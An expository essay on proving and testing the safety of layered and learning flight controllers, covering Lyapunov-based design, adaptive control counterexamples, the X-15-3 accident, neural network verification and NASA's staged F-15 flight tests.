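Brooks later acknowledged that nobody had produced a decent mathematical analysis of his ideas. Harper and Winfield quote this remark in *A Methodology for Provably Stable Behaviour-based Intelligent Control* and set out to supply one, with safety-critical systems in mind. They worked with Connell's version of the architecture, in which each behaviour module produces an output only in some situations and otherwise lets lower-priority modules control the machine. They preferred this version because an analyst can trace a wrong movement back to the module that caused it.

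They wanted to prove liveness, which means that the system achieves its purpose, and safety, which means that it avoids every condition known to be hazardous. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, an aircraft that never leaves the hangar is very safe in this sense but has no liveness.

Harper and Winfield used Lyapunov functions to express these properties mathematically. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state of the machine, zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If V keeps falling, the machine approaches its goal, much as a marble in a bowl loses energy and settles at the bottom. Engineers usually take a finished controller and search for a V that proves it stable, but failing to find one doesn't show that the controller is unstable. Harper and Winfield instead chose V first and then looked for commands that would make it fall.

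There is an obstacle to doing this with real machines. Motors and control surfaces produce forces, which change a machine's speed only gradually. If a robot is moving away from its goal, V will rise for a while whatever the controller commands. Harper and Winfield therefore extended the theory to allow V to rise, provided that the rise is slowing down fast enough. Suppose V starts at V₀ and is rising at a rate of at most r, and the controller can reduce that rate by at least d every second. Then V never exceeds

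V_max = V₀ + r² ÷ 2d

This has the same form as the formula for a car's braking distance. With r = 4 and d = 2, for example, V can rise by at most 4. If the analysis is valid only up to V = 10, the machine must start with V no higher than 6.

In the design procedure, called Direct Lyapunov Design, the engineer obtains a model of the machine, defines the goal, and lays a grid of points over the states around that goal. At each point the engineer works out which available command slows the rise of V most and stores it in a table. In operation, the controller looks up commands in the table.

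The finished controller does not learn. Harper and Winfield left machine learning out because they considered generalising from examples logically unsound and so a poor basis for a safety argument. They acknowledge that their own procedure has a similar weakness. They calculate stability at the grid points and assume that it holds in between, which does not strictly prove that the controller is stable. They thought this assumption reasonable for machines whose motion varies smoothly.

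### Fitting the layers together

The extended theory also describes how the layers should share control. While V is already falling, a module can leave the machine to the layers below. It overrides them only when their behaviour stops leading towards its goal. The engineer can calculate when a higher layer should intervene, which Brooks's scheme leaves to the builder's judgement.

However, the rule for when a module may do nothing is slightly too permissive. Suppose a robot is two metres from its goal and moving towards it at one metre per second, while friction slows it in proportion to its speed. It could drift to rest a metre short. Its distance from the goal would shrink the whole way, so V would keep falling and the module would never act. Requiring V to fall at some minimum rate would prevent this.

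Harper and Winfield also needed a rule for which modules should take priority. In his 2000 paper, Harper proposed the Space-time Distance Principle, which assigns behaviour over longer distances or times to higher layers. A robot's reaction to a chair leg a few inches away would go at the bottom, and its journey across the building nearer the top. "Distance" here can also mean a difference in speed or angle. Harper had by then tried his ideas on a simulated cart that moves back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright, and he wrote that it would not be reasonable to call the principles properly validated. *Direct Lyapunov design* (Harper and Winfield, 2002) again reported stable behaviour in an inverted-pendulum simulation.

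The full methodology gives priority to whichever module is active for less of the time. Suppose one module is active 75% of the time and another 12.5%, at unrelated moments. The less active module loses 75% of its output if the busier one has priority, while the busier one loses only 12.5% if the order is reversed. Harper and Winfield prove that this ordering minimises interference on average. But an average can be the wrong measure for safety, because a module that is active for one second in a thousand could take over just as the module below it was about to prevent a collision.

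The stability calculation for each ordinary module is valid only within some region of states, and a higher layer might push the machine outside it. The system therefore also has protection modules, which take control if that is about to happen and steer the machine back. Higher layers override lower ones among the ordinary modules, but the order is reversed for protection modules, so the lowest layer's protection overrides all the others.

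This is the most direct attempt in the subsumption literature to ensure preservation by design. A new layer can take any action as long as the machine stays in the region where the earlier calculations apply. The argument depends on the protection modules, which must detect the edge of that region correctly and have enough control left to turn the machine round before it reaches that edge.

### How far did the tests get?

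Harper and Winfield tested the methodology on a simulated aircraft that had to fly straight and level at 67 metres per second (about 240 km/h), a task like a car's cruise control. A bottom layer controlled velocity, and a higher-priority layer controlled attitude, which is the direction the aircraft points and how it is tilted. Both layers had protection modules. The researchers started the aircraft from various conditions and plotted what happened.

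In every plotted run, the attitude converged on a small region around the goal of straight and level flight, although in some runs the aircraft first moved further away. Because the modules disturbed one another, the system achieved only marginal stability (staying near the goal) rather than asymptotic stability (reaching the goal and staying there). The velocities also converged, but became very noisy near the goal. Harper and Winfield attribute the noise to conflicts between modules, and suggest that the velocity modules may have been more sensitive to these conflicts because they responded to every disturbance, however small.

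So two layers, each designed to be stable, remained stable when combined. This supports the preservation premise for those layers. But the simulation assumed that control surfaces move instantly, which real ones can't, and Harper and Winfield warn that the same tables might not work on a real aircraft.

The experiment tested only liveness. For safety, Harper and Winfield planned to treat a hazard as the opposite of a goal and prove that the system is unstable around it, so that its state always moves away. Ordinary instability is too weak for this. The top of a hill is unstable for a ball, but a ball with enough speed will still roll over it. The method needs a proof that the machine never comes within a certain distance of the hazard. Harper and Winfield list this theorem as future work, so the design procedure has no step for choosing commands that avoid hazards.

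Harper and Winfield (2006), in *Designing intelligent control systems for safety critical applications*, also argued that a controller that only looks up tables needs no stored program or working memory, so it could run on simple logic circuits instead of a microprocessor. Simple circuits have fewer ways to fail, so engineers can analyse their failures in more depth. This advantage for certification depends on the table staying fixed, whereas a controller that learns in service would keep rewriting it.

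### Can a new layer make a safe one unsafe?

The most damaging criticism of layering came from people who had tried it. Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who found that subsumption was not modular enough. Hartley wrote that upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so engineers cannot design them independently, and a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle can mean redesigning the whole controller. If this is right, building in increments loses much of its intended benefit. Hartley also objected to the fixed order of priority, since a low-level behaviour should sometimes override a higher one.

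Trouble can also arise when no layer is faulty. A sonar error sometimes made Brooks's robot choose a goal on the far side of a wall. The robot drove up to the wall until the pull of the goal roughly balanced the push of the wall, and stopped there because Avoid ignored such small net forces. Both goal-seeking and avoidance were working as designed. This did no harm, because another module eventually detected that the robot was idle and started a search for a new goal. But an aircraft cannot wait in mid-air while its software searches for one.

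The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. Forty behaviours make 780 pairs, and some problems arise only when three or more behaviours are active at once. The fortieth behaviour may be as simple as the first, but it can interfere with 39 others. This makes it harder to satisfy the premise that each step is small enough to examine, which seemed the easiest one to satisfy. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks himself listed how independent behaviours can be, and how much they must interfere with each other, among the field's open problems.

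Protection modules partly answer this criticism, because they let low-level behaviour override high-level behaviour when necessary. Gat describes another answer, in which higher layers advise lower ones instead of overriding them. In a small robot called Tooth, completed in 1989, the higher layer's output was an input to the lower layer, which took it into account when producing its own commands. Tooth searched for polystyrene coffee cups, picked them up and brought them to a light bulb. According to Gat, Tooth and a later outdoor robot with the same kind of software ran many dozens of trials without failing. However, nobody could give either robot a different task without rewriting its control program.

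Advice makes preservation easier to check. If engineers can show that the lower layer stays clear of obstacles for every heading it could receive, they don't have to examine the higher layer's software to know that the robot won't hit anything. They can replace the higher layer, or let it learn, and the result still holds. But the lower layer must handle the worst possible advice, which may make it so cautious that the advice has little effect.

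Learning makes this choice more important. None of the robots described here changed its control parameters in service, although Brooks remarked that the avoidance layer's overshoots might be an interesting basis for adapting some of those parameters. An engineer can examine an ordinary layer once, when adding it, but the examination of a layer that learns in service has to cover every set of parameters it could reach. One way is to prove limits on the learning rule, as researchers have tried to do with Lyapunov functions for adaptive controllers. If the bottom layer learns, all the layers above it depend on behavior that may have changed since engineers tested the layers together.

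### Do increments postpone the hard cases?

Early increments are usually the easy ones, so a project can succeed for years while its developers learn little about the final problem. For example, Leveson wrote that an automated highway demonstration left out tunnels and bridges, as well as most of the difficult problems, including how automated cars would merge with ordinary traffic. Going from an empty straight road to a busy junction is a big step, and if it requires a different vision system, the developers also lose much of the evidence they gathered on the straight road.

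Even judged by itself, the demonstration was a poor first increment, because the car swerved at a shadow on a straight, closed road. Under a stricter version of the step-by-step argument, the developers would have stopped there before adding anything. Leveson's observation is therefore as much evidence against moving on too soon as it is against building in increments.

Robotics had been through something similar decades earlier. Harper describes robots of the 1960s and 1970s that stacked simple blocks in rooms with plain walls. They worked, though slowly, but much of their success came from the careful preparation of the rooms. Outdoors, among ordinary objects, they failed almost completely, partly because of shadows. A robot might recognise an object at noon but misclassify it in the late afternoon, when its long shadow changed its apparent shape. Success in the prepared rooms therefore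 did not show that the robots would work elsewhere.

One reply is to put the hard cases first. Brooks refused to build an artificial environment for his robot and dealt with moving objects in the lowest layer. Other projects, he wrote, had traditionally put off moving objects "beyond the scientific life of the project". Dealing with them first was probably his best decision for safety, since every later layer had to work among moving people from the start. He still postponed some difficulties. The people moved slowly, and he used a simpler sonar-based method because the stereo vision meant to guide the goal-seeking layer was unfinished.

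Another reply is that an early increment can be useful if its makers specify exactly where it applies and use it only there. "Safe on a straight, closed road in even light" is a modest claim that can be true, and the next increment can widen it. Test pilots similarly clear an aircraft to fly faster or higher in stages. The list of conditions is difficult to write because it can exclude only the hazards that somebody has thought of. For example, a developer who has not realised that a four-inch shadow matters will not include "in even light" in the list.

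Adaptive flight controllers are meant to handle unpredicted damage, which is the hard case, but a cautious programme will begin with an undamaged aircraft. Engineers can bring the tests closer to real damage by imitating particular failures on that aircraft, such as a jammed control surface, and adding more severe ones as they gain confidence. This gives them evidence about the failures they imitated, but they still have to argue that the controller will cope with others.

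## What can be proved or tested before the system operates?

Imitating failures on a healthy aircraft shows how a controller performs under those failures. A mathematical proof can cover more cases, because it can hold for every value of an unknown quantity, including untested values. Most stability proofs for learning controllers use Lyapunov functions, as Harper and Winfield did for a controller that did not learn. For a learning controller, the function must include the learned parameters as well as the state of the machine.

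### A proof for a plant that nobody has measured

The smallest useful example has one state and one parameter. Let x be a machine's deviation from where it should be, and suppose that

x' = ax + u

Here x' is the rate at which x changes, u is the controller's command, and a is a constant that the engineer does not know. If a is positive and the controller does nothing, any deviation grows exponentially. The controller therefore pushes back in proportion to the deviation, and raises its gain k for as long as a deviation remains:

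u = −kx

k' = γx²

The constant γ is the learning gain. Together the equations give x' = (a − k)x, so the deviation shrinks once k exceeds a. The engineer has to show that k will exceed a, whatever a is, and that k will not keep growing forever.

To do this, pick any number k* larger than a and define

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

V is zero when x = 0 and k = k*, and positive everywhere else. Its rate of change is

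V' = x·x' + (k − k*)·k'/γ = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = (a − k*)x²

The changing gain k cancels out. Since k* is larger than a, V' is never positive, so V never rises above its initial value and neither x nor k can grow without limit. Because k never decreases and is bounded, it must settle. It can settle only if x², which drives it, goes to zero, so x must also go to zero. Lavretsky (2024), in *Adaptive Control*, covers Barbalat's lemma, the general tool for this last step.

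With a = γ = 1, x(0) = 1 and k(0) = 0, the equations can be solved exactly. Dividing x' by k' and integrating gives

x² + (k − 1)² = 2

so x and k move along a circle. The deviation rises to √2, or about 1.41, after 0.6 seconds, when k reaches 1. It then decays, and k settles at 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

Real aircraft have many states, so x is now a list of states. For a fixed linear system x' = Ax, where A is a matrix, Jacklin sets out the standard method. The engineer chooses any positive-definite matrix Q, solves AᵀP + PA = −Q for P, and takes V = xᵀPx. The system is stable exactly when P is also positive-definite, which means that V is positive for every x other than zero. For nonlinear systems, engineers searched for V by trial and error until sum-of-squares programming made the search more systematic.

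Jacklin objects that such proofs need a mathematical description of the plant, so if damage changes the aircraft, they no longer establish anything about its stability. The small example shows that this objection is partly too strong, because its proof works for any a. If damage suddenly changed a from 1 to 3, x would grow for a while, k would climb past 3, and the same argument would apply from the new starting point. But the proof depends on the form of the equation. If the damage reversed the effect of the controls, so that x' = ax − u, the controller would produce x' = (a + k)x, and each increase in k would make x grow faster.

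### What the proof leaves out

The proof shows that x eventually goes to zero, but not how long that takes or how large x gets first. The proof still holds with γ = 0.01 instead of 1, but x climbs to about 10 before it starts to fall. If one unit of x were 10 degrees of roll, the controller with γ = 1 would let the aircraft roll to 14 degrees, and the one with γ = 0.01 would let it roll to 100 degrees, past vertical. Jacklin and colleagues make the same point about realistic systems, where the theory shows that errors end up within some bound but gives no way to calculate the bound or the time needed to reach it. They say that a system learning to fly an aircraft may have only a few seconds to do so.

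The proof also doesn't show that the controller learns anything true about the plant. In the example, k settles at 2.41, although a is 1 and any gain above 1 would be enough. If x starts at 2 instead of 1, k settles at about 3.24. The number k* can be anything above a and exists only in the proof, so a tester has no correct value to compare k with.

Sensor noise makes k keep rising after the machine has settled, because the learning rule squares the measured deviation and the square of a random error is never negative. With rapid noise of typical size 0.1, k rises by about 0.01 a second, or 36 an hour, and the rule never lowers it.

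Raising k does no harm in the equation x' = ax + u, but it does in a real machine, because sensors, computers and actuators take time to respond. If the control action arrives 0.1 seconds late, this loop becomes unstable once k passes about 15. An engineer who froze the gain at 2.41 would find a comfortable gain margin, a factor of about six. If k then kept adapting, noise would push it past the limit in about twenty minutes. The machine would start to oscillate, and the larger deviations would raise k faster, making the oscillation worse. A single large disturbance could have the same effect without any noise, because k rises to about 16 from a start at x = 15, according to the formula for the circle.

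The usual remedies are to cap the gain or to stop learning when the error is small. Both help, but the cap must lie above a and below the gain at which the delay causes trouble, so the engineer needs information about the plant that the adaptive controller was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The counterexamples of Rohrs and colleagues

In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT showed that this kind of failure could occur outside toy examples. They simulated adaptive controllers that had stability proofs on a simple plant with one slow response and two much faster ones that the designer had left out of the model. Engineers often leave out such fast responses, and with a fixed controller this usually causes no trouble. An ordinary fixed feedback loop on this plant would remain stable up to a gain of about 17.

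In one simulation, the command included an oscillation at 16.1 radians per second, about two and a half cycles a second. At that frequency, the two neglected responses delayed the plant's output so much that it moved exactly opposite to the input. In another simulation, the command was constant and a modest oscillating disturbance affected the measured output. In both cases, the adaptation kept raising the gain until the loop became unstable. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not rely on the adaptive algorithms of the time if the plant had dynamics missing from the model, as every real plant does.

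The proofs were correct, but their assumptions did not hold for the plants. Researchers then modified the learning rules to limit the parameters, let them leak back towards safe values, or pause learning when the error is within the noise. They also developed proofs that allow for bounded disturbances. These modifications deal with the counterexamples fairly well if the engineer can say how large the disturbances and unmodelled dynamics are, but they do not remove the conflict between fast learning and safety. Jacklin cites results in which fast learning caused instability with noise and unmodelled dynamics present.

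### The X-15 accident

An adaptive controller with no stability proof was involved in a fatal accident on 15 November 1967, when the X-15-3, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) describe it as the first and only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

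The controller, Honeywell's MH-96, was designed to keep its gains as high as was safe. According to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, it filtered its own output to pick out oscillations at around half a cycle per second, where instability was likely to appear. It lowered the gains when the size of these oscillations exceeded a fixed threshold and raised them otherwise. Its gains could therefore fall, unlike k in the example, but the design deliberately kept the aircraft near the edge of instability. The controller worked well for years. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as high as or higher than the two X-15s with fixed gains, especially during re-entry.

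On the fatal flight, an electrical disturbance at 85,000 feet slightly degraded control. The aircraft drifted off heading, and by its peak altitude of 266,000 feet it was pointing 15 degrees to the right. It drifted further, started to descend at right angles to its flight path, and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but into an upside-down dive. The MH-96 then went into a limit cycle, an oscillation that the control loop itself sustains, which prevented recovery from the dive.

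Dydek and colleagues reconstructed this sequence from the radio transcript and simulated it using a detailed model of the aircraft and the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface, which serves as both elevator and aileron. The simulated aircraft drifted by about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the top of its climb, and spun, and its adaptive gains went into a limit cycle. A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre was excessive in the real flight but normal in the simulation. Unlike the real aircraft, the simulated one never recovered from the spin, probably because Adams used techniques that the model did not include.

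They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern controller whose stability they could prove. It has a conventional part, with gains scheduled for ten points along the planned flight, and an adaptive part designed to restore the behaviour of an undamaged aircraft. The adaptive part accounts for the limited range of the control surfaces, and its learning rule includes a term that keeps the parameters within a set limit. As in the small example, the designer must know which way each control acts. In simulation with the same 80% loss, the new controller completed the flight nearly as well as with no failure.

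Dydek and colleagues conclude that with a modern controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. Their simulations don't support so broad a claim, because they tested only one failure, a loss of effectiveness. They guessed the size of that loss, and they had designed the controller to handle that kind of failure. The underlying theorem, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* by Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, holds when the commands "vary sufficiently slowly", which an emergency may not allow. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) are more cautious, writing of how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

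The larger gap is that the simulations replaced the pilot, Adams, with a PID controller that steered towards the planned trajectory. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data to find that electrical, control and instrument failures substantially affected Adams's decisions. They also blame oversights in the design of the cockpit interface. A better adaptive controller might not have corrected a pilot acting on misleading displays.

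NASA's accounts also place the start of the accident outside the controller. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces it to an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment, which spread into the guidance and control systems. NASA (2015) adds that engineers had considered several of the anomalies, including the limit cycle, harmless within their own subsystems. This matters for building in increments, because anyone arguing for safety one subsystem at a time would have judged all of these anomalies harmless.

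### Do the learned weights have to be right?

The controller in the small example stabilised its plant without learning the plant's true parameter. That may not be good enough if conditions change, as a case with two weights shows. Suppose an output depends on two sensor readings φ₁ and φ₂, with true weights 3 and 1, and the two sensors always agree at first. A learning rule that starts with both weights at 0 will end at 2 and 2, and one that starts at 5 and 1 will end at 4 and 0. Both pairs add up to 4, as the true weights do, so both predict the output perfectly while the sensors agree. If damage to the wing then makes the second sensor read 0 while the first reads 1, the true output is 3, but the first pair predicts 2 and the second predicts 4.

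Learning is certain to find the true weights only if the inputs keep varying in enough independent ways, a condition called persistent excitation. For two inputs it requires some period T and some positive number α such that, over every interval of length T,

∫ (c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂)² dt ≥ α

for every choice of c₁ and c₂ with c₁² + c₂² = 1. In words, no fixed combination of the inputs may stay close to zero. Two sensors that always agree fail this test, because φ₁ − φ₂ is zero the whole time. If the condition holds, the model has the right form and there is no noise, standard learning rules bring the weights to their true values at an exponential rate. So persistent excitation also supplies a speed of convergence, which the Lyapunov proof lacked.

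Good control tends to remove the excitation needed for learning, so a controller that is flying well starts to fit its weights to noise. Jacklin and colleagues warn that, if left alone, it may learn that the controls have almost no effect on the aircraft. Engineers can prevent this by adding a small deliberate wobble to the commands. This improves learning but makes the flight less steady, which would be least welcome on a damaged aircraft. They can also switch learning off when the error is small, which leaves the weights at whatever values they have at that point. Jacklin considers both fixes hard to verify by analysis but fairly easy to evaluate in simulation.

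Neural networks make the weights even less certain. They often have more parameters than the aircraft has independent ways of moving, so many sets of weights can be locally best, meaning that any small change makes the error larger. A learning rule that always reduces the error stops at the first such set it reaches, which depends on the starting weights. Adaptive software is still deterministic, as Jacklin and colleagues concede, so the same inputs and starting weights produce the same result, which makes laboratory tests repeatable. But a controller may have to restart in flight, after a computer reboot or when the pilot switches adaptation on, and it will then start from conditions that the laboratory tests did not cover.

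Good tracking in a test does not show that the controller is ready for the next failure. Jacklin suggests first testing the learning algorithm on its own, using artificial aircraft models whose correct weights are unique and known. This test would catch an algorithm that fails even in ideal conditions, but it could not verify a network with too many weights for a unique answer.

### From desktop model to piloted simulator

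Proofs leave out speed, noise and delay, so engineers have to test their effects in simulation. Jacklin and colleagues advise using the simplest simulator as much as possible and moving only the most promising designs to more realistic and expensive simulators.

The desktop simulation usually contains a linear model of the aircraft. It is good for comparing learning rules and finding roughly where they become unstable, but it can't represent some important failures. For example, a stuck rudder pushes the aircraft constantly to one side, and a linear model has no term for a constant push. A workstation simulation can represent such failures because it includes nonlinear aerodynamics, sensor errors and actuator responses. Engineers give it standard inputs such as steps, frequency sweeps, and doublets, in which the control moves one way and then the other.

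After that, engineers start replacing the models with real equipment. They test on the actual flight computer because computers differ in how they calculate and handle exceptional values. They may then connect the simulation to the aircraft on the ground, or to an "iron bird", a test rig with real actuators and wiring. A delay like the one in the small example might first appear here. Piloted simulation is the last step before flight.

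DO-178B gives credit for high-fidelity simulation, which may be the only practical evidence of how a controller handles damage, since developers won't deliberately break a wing in flight. The developer must then show that the simulator is realistic in the conditions where data are scarcest. Belcastro, in *Validation and Verification of Future Integrated Safety-Critical Systems Operating under Off-Nominal Conditions*, reports that ordinary transport simulators extrapolated outside the range of their wind-tunnel data. One standard database held the pitching effect constant once the wing met the air at more than about 22 degrees. New wind-tunnel tests showed a stronger effect beyond that angle and a much weaker elevator than the one simulated. A controller tuned on the old simulator would therefore have had less control from the elevator than it was designed for.

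Belcastro's group at NASA's Langley Research Center also measured the effects of damage, including holes in wings and missing wingtips, control surfaces and engines. The group tested clean holes and straight cuts, one at a time. Computer models of the airflow matched the trends in lift and roll well but the magnitudes less well. This may be acceptable for a learning controller, which is supposed to correct for wrong magnitudes, but the engineers still need to know how large the errors could be.

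### How many runs would be enough?

A simple test plan tries every combination of values for the uncertain parameters. Three parameters at five values each need 5³ = 125 runs. (Jacklin's paper gives 243, which is 3⁵, evidently a misprint.) Eleven parameters at five values each need about 49 million runs, which would take more than fifteen years on one computer at ten seconds a run.

Even a fine grid can miss a sudden change between its points. In an analysis Belcastro describes, a small-scale transport aircraft in a steady turn behaved normally at 90 feet per second. At 87 it left the turn and swung violently and repeatedly while slowly descending, and at 85, almost exactly its stalling speed, its motion became chaotic. Tests at 90 and 100 feet per second would not have revealed this. Harper and Winfield's assumption that stability holds between grid points would have failed here.

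Random sampling, known as the Monte Carlo method, avoids the explosion in the number of combinations. But as with failure-free flight hours, 95% confidence in a failure probability below one in a billion would take about three billion simulated runs without a failure, however many parameters there are. Random sampling is therefore better suited to finding common faults, and its results apply only to the simulated aircraft and the assumed spread of conditions.

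Engineers can instead search for failures deliberately. RASCLE, a tool from Langley, runs a simulation, calculates which change in the parameters reduces stability fastest, and takes its next step in that direction. ANCT scores how badly each run violates the tester's criteria, then uses a genetic algorithm to combine and vary the highest-scoring cases to find worse ones. Such tools find dangerous regions with far fewer runs than a grid. However, a search that always moves towards lower stability can end in one bad region and miss a separate, worse one, so finding no failures is only moderate evidence that the controller is safe.

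*Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet, 2010) describes tests of a 2001 research model of a NASA flight controller, in which neural networks add corrections to a PID controller. The model had no deliberately planted errors. The tests varied eight PID parameters and three learning gains, with five ranges for each. They used 487 runs, rather than all 49 million combinations, chosen to include every combination of ranges for any three of these eleven settings.

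Slightly over half of the runs failed, with outputs that were no longer numbers. A machine-learning tool used to find what the failures had in common showed that one PID gain for roll mattered most. Fewer than a tenth of the runs succeeded when that gain was between 0.54 and 0.60, but no range of it was safe. These failures disappeared when the neural networks were removed.

Thompson and colleagues next tried a model checker, a program that explores every state a piece of software can reach. It ran out of memory on the whole controller during the first pass through the loop, so they gave it only the code for the roll network, with a set of inputs that had caused a failure in the simulations. The model checker traced the fault to an exponential function that received a number without any check on its size. Limiting that number eliminated the failures.

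A stability proof would not have found this bug, because the exponential of a large number is always finite in mathematics but can overflow in a computer. The methods worked best in combination, because random testing alone revealed the failures but not their cause, and the model checker could identify the cause only after the simulations had narrowed the problem down. However, Thompson and colleagues were testing research code without its original requirements, so they could look only for behaviour that would be wrong in any aircraft.

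### Freezing the network and bounding its error

Many of these difficulties disappear if the network stops learning before it enters service. If the frozen network replaces something engineers already trust, such as a table of aerodynamic data, they can try to find the largest difference between the two. Belcastro reports that NASA evaluated fixed networks for this use. In the early 2000s, Radoslaw Zakrzewski, and then Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski, worked on ways to bound the error over the whole range of inputs, which testing at selected points cannot do by itself.

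The basic idea is to test the network on a grid and then limit how much it can change between grid points. Take a small network with one input and two neurons:

f(x) = v₁·tanh(w₁x + b₁) + v₂·tanh(w₂x + b₂)

The tanh curve is S-shaped and its slope is never more than 1, so the slope of f is never steeper than |v₁w₁| + |v₂w₂|. With v₁ = 2, w₁ = 1, v₂ = −1 and w₂ = 0.5, that limit is 2.5. Suppose the slope of the table is at most 0.5, the grid points are 0.01 apart, and the largest error at any grid point is 0.02. No input is more than 0.005 from a grid point, so the error anywhere is at most

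0.02 + (2.5 + 0.5) × 0.005 = 0.035

This method uses a finite number of tests to guarantee that the network agrees with the table for infinitely many inputs. One input that ranges from 0 to 10 takes about a thousand tests, but four such inputs would take about a trillion, so the method suits networks with few inputs. The guarantee covers only agreement with the table, so if the table is wrong for a damaged wing, the network will be wrong too.

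Modern neural network verifiers reach similar guarantees without a uniform grid. They calculate limits on each neuron's output for a whole region of inputs, and split the region when the limits are too loose. Reluplex, an early success published by Guy Katz and colleagues in 2017, checked properties of experimental networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network had five inputs and 300 neurons, and some properties took hours to check. By 2025 the leading tools, such as α,β-CROWN, could settle most of these in seconds or minutes. They could also verify image-recognition networks with millions of parameters, but only for very small changes to a given picture.

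In 2026 the basic limits are the same. For the most common type of network, exact verification is NP-complete, so the time needed in the worst cases probably grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Verifiers can easily handle small controllers with a handful of inputs, but generally not large networks over their full range of inputs. Proving something about a flight is harder than proving something about a single output, because the verifier has to follow all the possible states of the aircraft repeatedly through the network and the aircraft's dynamics. It overestimates the set of states a little at each step, and after enough steps the set may be too large to prove anything useful.

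Each result also holds for only one set of weights. To cover a network that kept learning in flight, a verifier would have to treat every adjustable weight as another input.

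## How was a learning controller brought into flight by stages?

Verifying a fixed set of weights helps little if the weights change during flight. In 2006, NASA test pilots flew a modified F-15 fighter with neural networks that kept learning in the air, as part of the Intelligent Flight Control System programme. The design had a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded, but the engineers relied mostly on limiting what the networks could command, keeping a conventional controller ready to take over, and widening the tests only after the previous ones had gone well.

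The aircraft, an NF-15B, had flight computers in four redundant channels and no mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces. It also had canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, which later let the engineers make the aircraft less stable on purpose.

### Acting without learning, then learning without acting

The first network NASA flew on this aircraft did not learn in flight. Engineers trained it on wind-tunnel data to estimate how the aircraft responds at each speed and altitude, then froze its weights. A controller used the estimates to adjust its own settings. According to NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), pilots made 15 flights with it in spring 1999, at Mach 0.6 to 0.9 at 15,000 feet and Mach 0.85 to 1.4 at 35,000 feet.

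The main danger was that a wrong estimate would give the controller wrong settings. Tech Briefs reported that the flights showed the network could supply its estimates in real time, and that the aircraft achieved the top level of handling qualities. FlightGlobal, however, reported that the aircraft overshot somewhat in pitch and that some pilots found it "a bit sloppy". FlightGlobal also described software that relearned to fly the aircraft six times a second, but according to NASA, these flights validated only the parts that did not learn.

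In the next stage a second network learned during flight, but the controller did not use what it learned, so a learning error could spoil the data without disturbing the flight. Williams's *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* describes how this network estimated corrections to the wind-tunnel figures. When engineers later added the corrections to the simulation, the simulated aircraft handled better in pitch. SpaceNews reported that the team also checked whether the software could retain what it had learned about each flight condition.

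### The second generation

The first generation used indirect adaptation, and the second used direct adaptation, with networks that both learned and acted. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe the design and its first flights in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*.

A reference model converts the pilot's stick movement into the ideal response. Dynamic inversion then works backwards from this response, using a simplified model of the aircraft to find the control-surface positions that should produce it. A PID controller corrects the remaining errors. If a surface jams, the simplified model is wrong and the errors become larger than the PID controller can handle well. Three neural networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, add further corrections.

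These networks were much simpler than the name suggests. Each one multiplied its inputs by adjustable weights and added the results:

U = w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + w₃B₃ + …

The inputs B included the pilot's commands, the tracking errors and a constant. The pitch network had seven weights. Eighty times a second, the software changed each weight according to the rule

w' = −G(Z·B + L·|Z|·w)

Z is a signal calculated from the tracking error, and G sets how fast the network learns. The term with L pulls the weight back towards zero so that it does not grow too large.

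The engineers capped the size of the weights and gave the learning rule dead zones, which are ranges of small error within which a weight does not change. They flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with a healthy aircraft and set each dead zone at 120% of the error they saw. The dead zones were meant to keep the networks from fitting their weights to noise or adapting to a healthy aircraft.

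The controller changed a good deal before it flew. An early version had very high gains and handled simulated failures well, with the networks playing only a minor role. But the high gains risked exciting vibrations in the airframe, so the engineers lowered them. The controller then handled failures less well, and the networks played a larger role. The engineers also found that dynamic inversion in yaw was making the aircraft roll and pitch together after a failure, so they replaced it with a conventional yaw controller. They gave up on supersonic flight.

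Bomben and colleagues admit that all this tuning "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". If engineers have to adjust a learning controller in a simulator until it handles the failures they chose, its success with those failures is weaker evidence that it will handle others.

### From block diagram to flight computer

The engineers designed the networks as block diagrams, and a program converted the diagrams into C code. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes how the team checked for errors the conversion could have introduced. They ran one set of inputs with known outputs through the diagram, the C code on an ordinary computer, and the compiled code on the flight processor. The flight processor's results could not match exactly, because the aircraft's data bus carries 16-bit numbers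 and the software calculated with 64-bit ones, so the team accepted a small difference.

Before the final series of flights, the team also tested the new software against written requirements. Each test had a script, and both the test conductor and a witness judged whether it passed. The engineers corrected some discrepancies by changing a configuration file and left others unfixed, with procedures for working around them. Earlier, in St Louis, Boeing had connected real flight computers and cockpit equipment to a simulated aircraft. Pilots there found that the cockpit controls did not quite match their specification, and the project accepted this mismatch too.

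Piloted simulation also revealed a possible problem with the learning. Four of the yaw network's weights kept growing throughout a test with no failure present. The engineers accepted the result because the weights stayed well below one and caused only slight yaw when the pilot switched the system off, but the weights might have grown larger in a longer test.

The cockpit menus allowed about 450 combinations of failures and settings, many more than the team could test on the ground. The team tested a small subset and flew only those combinations.

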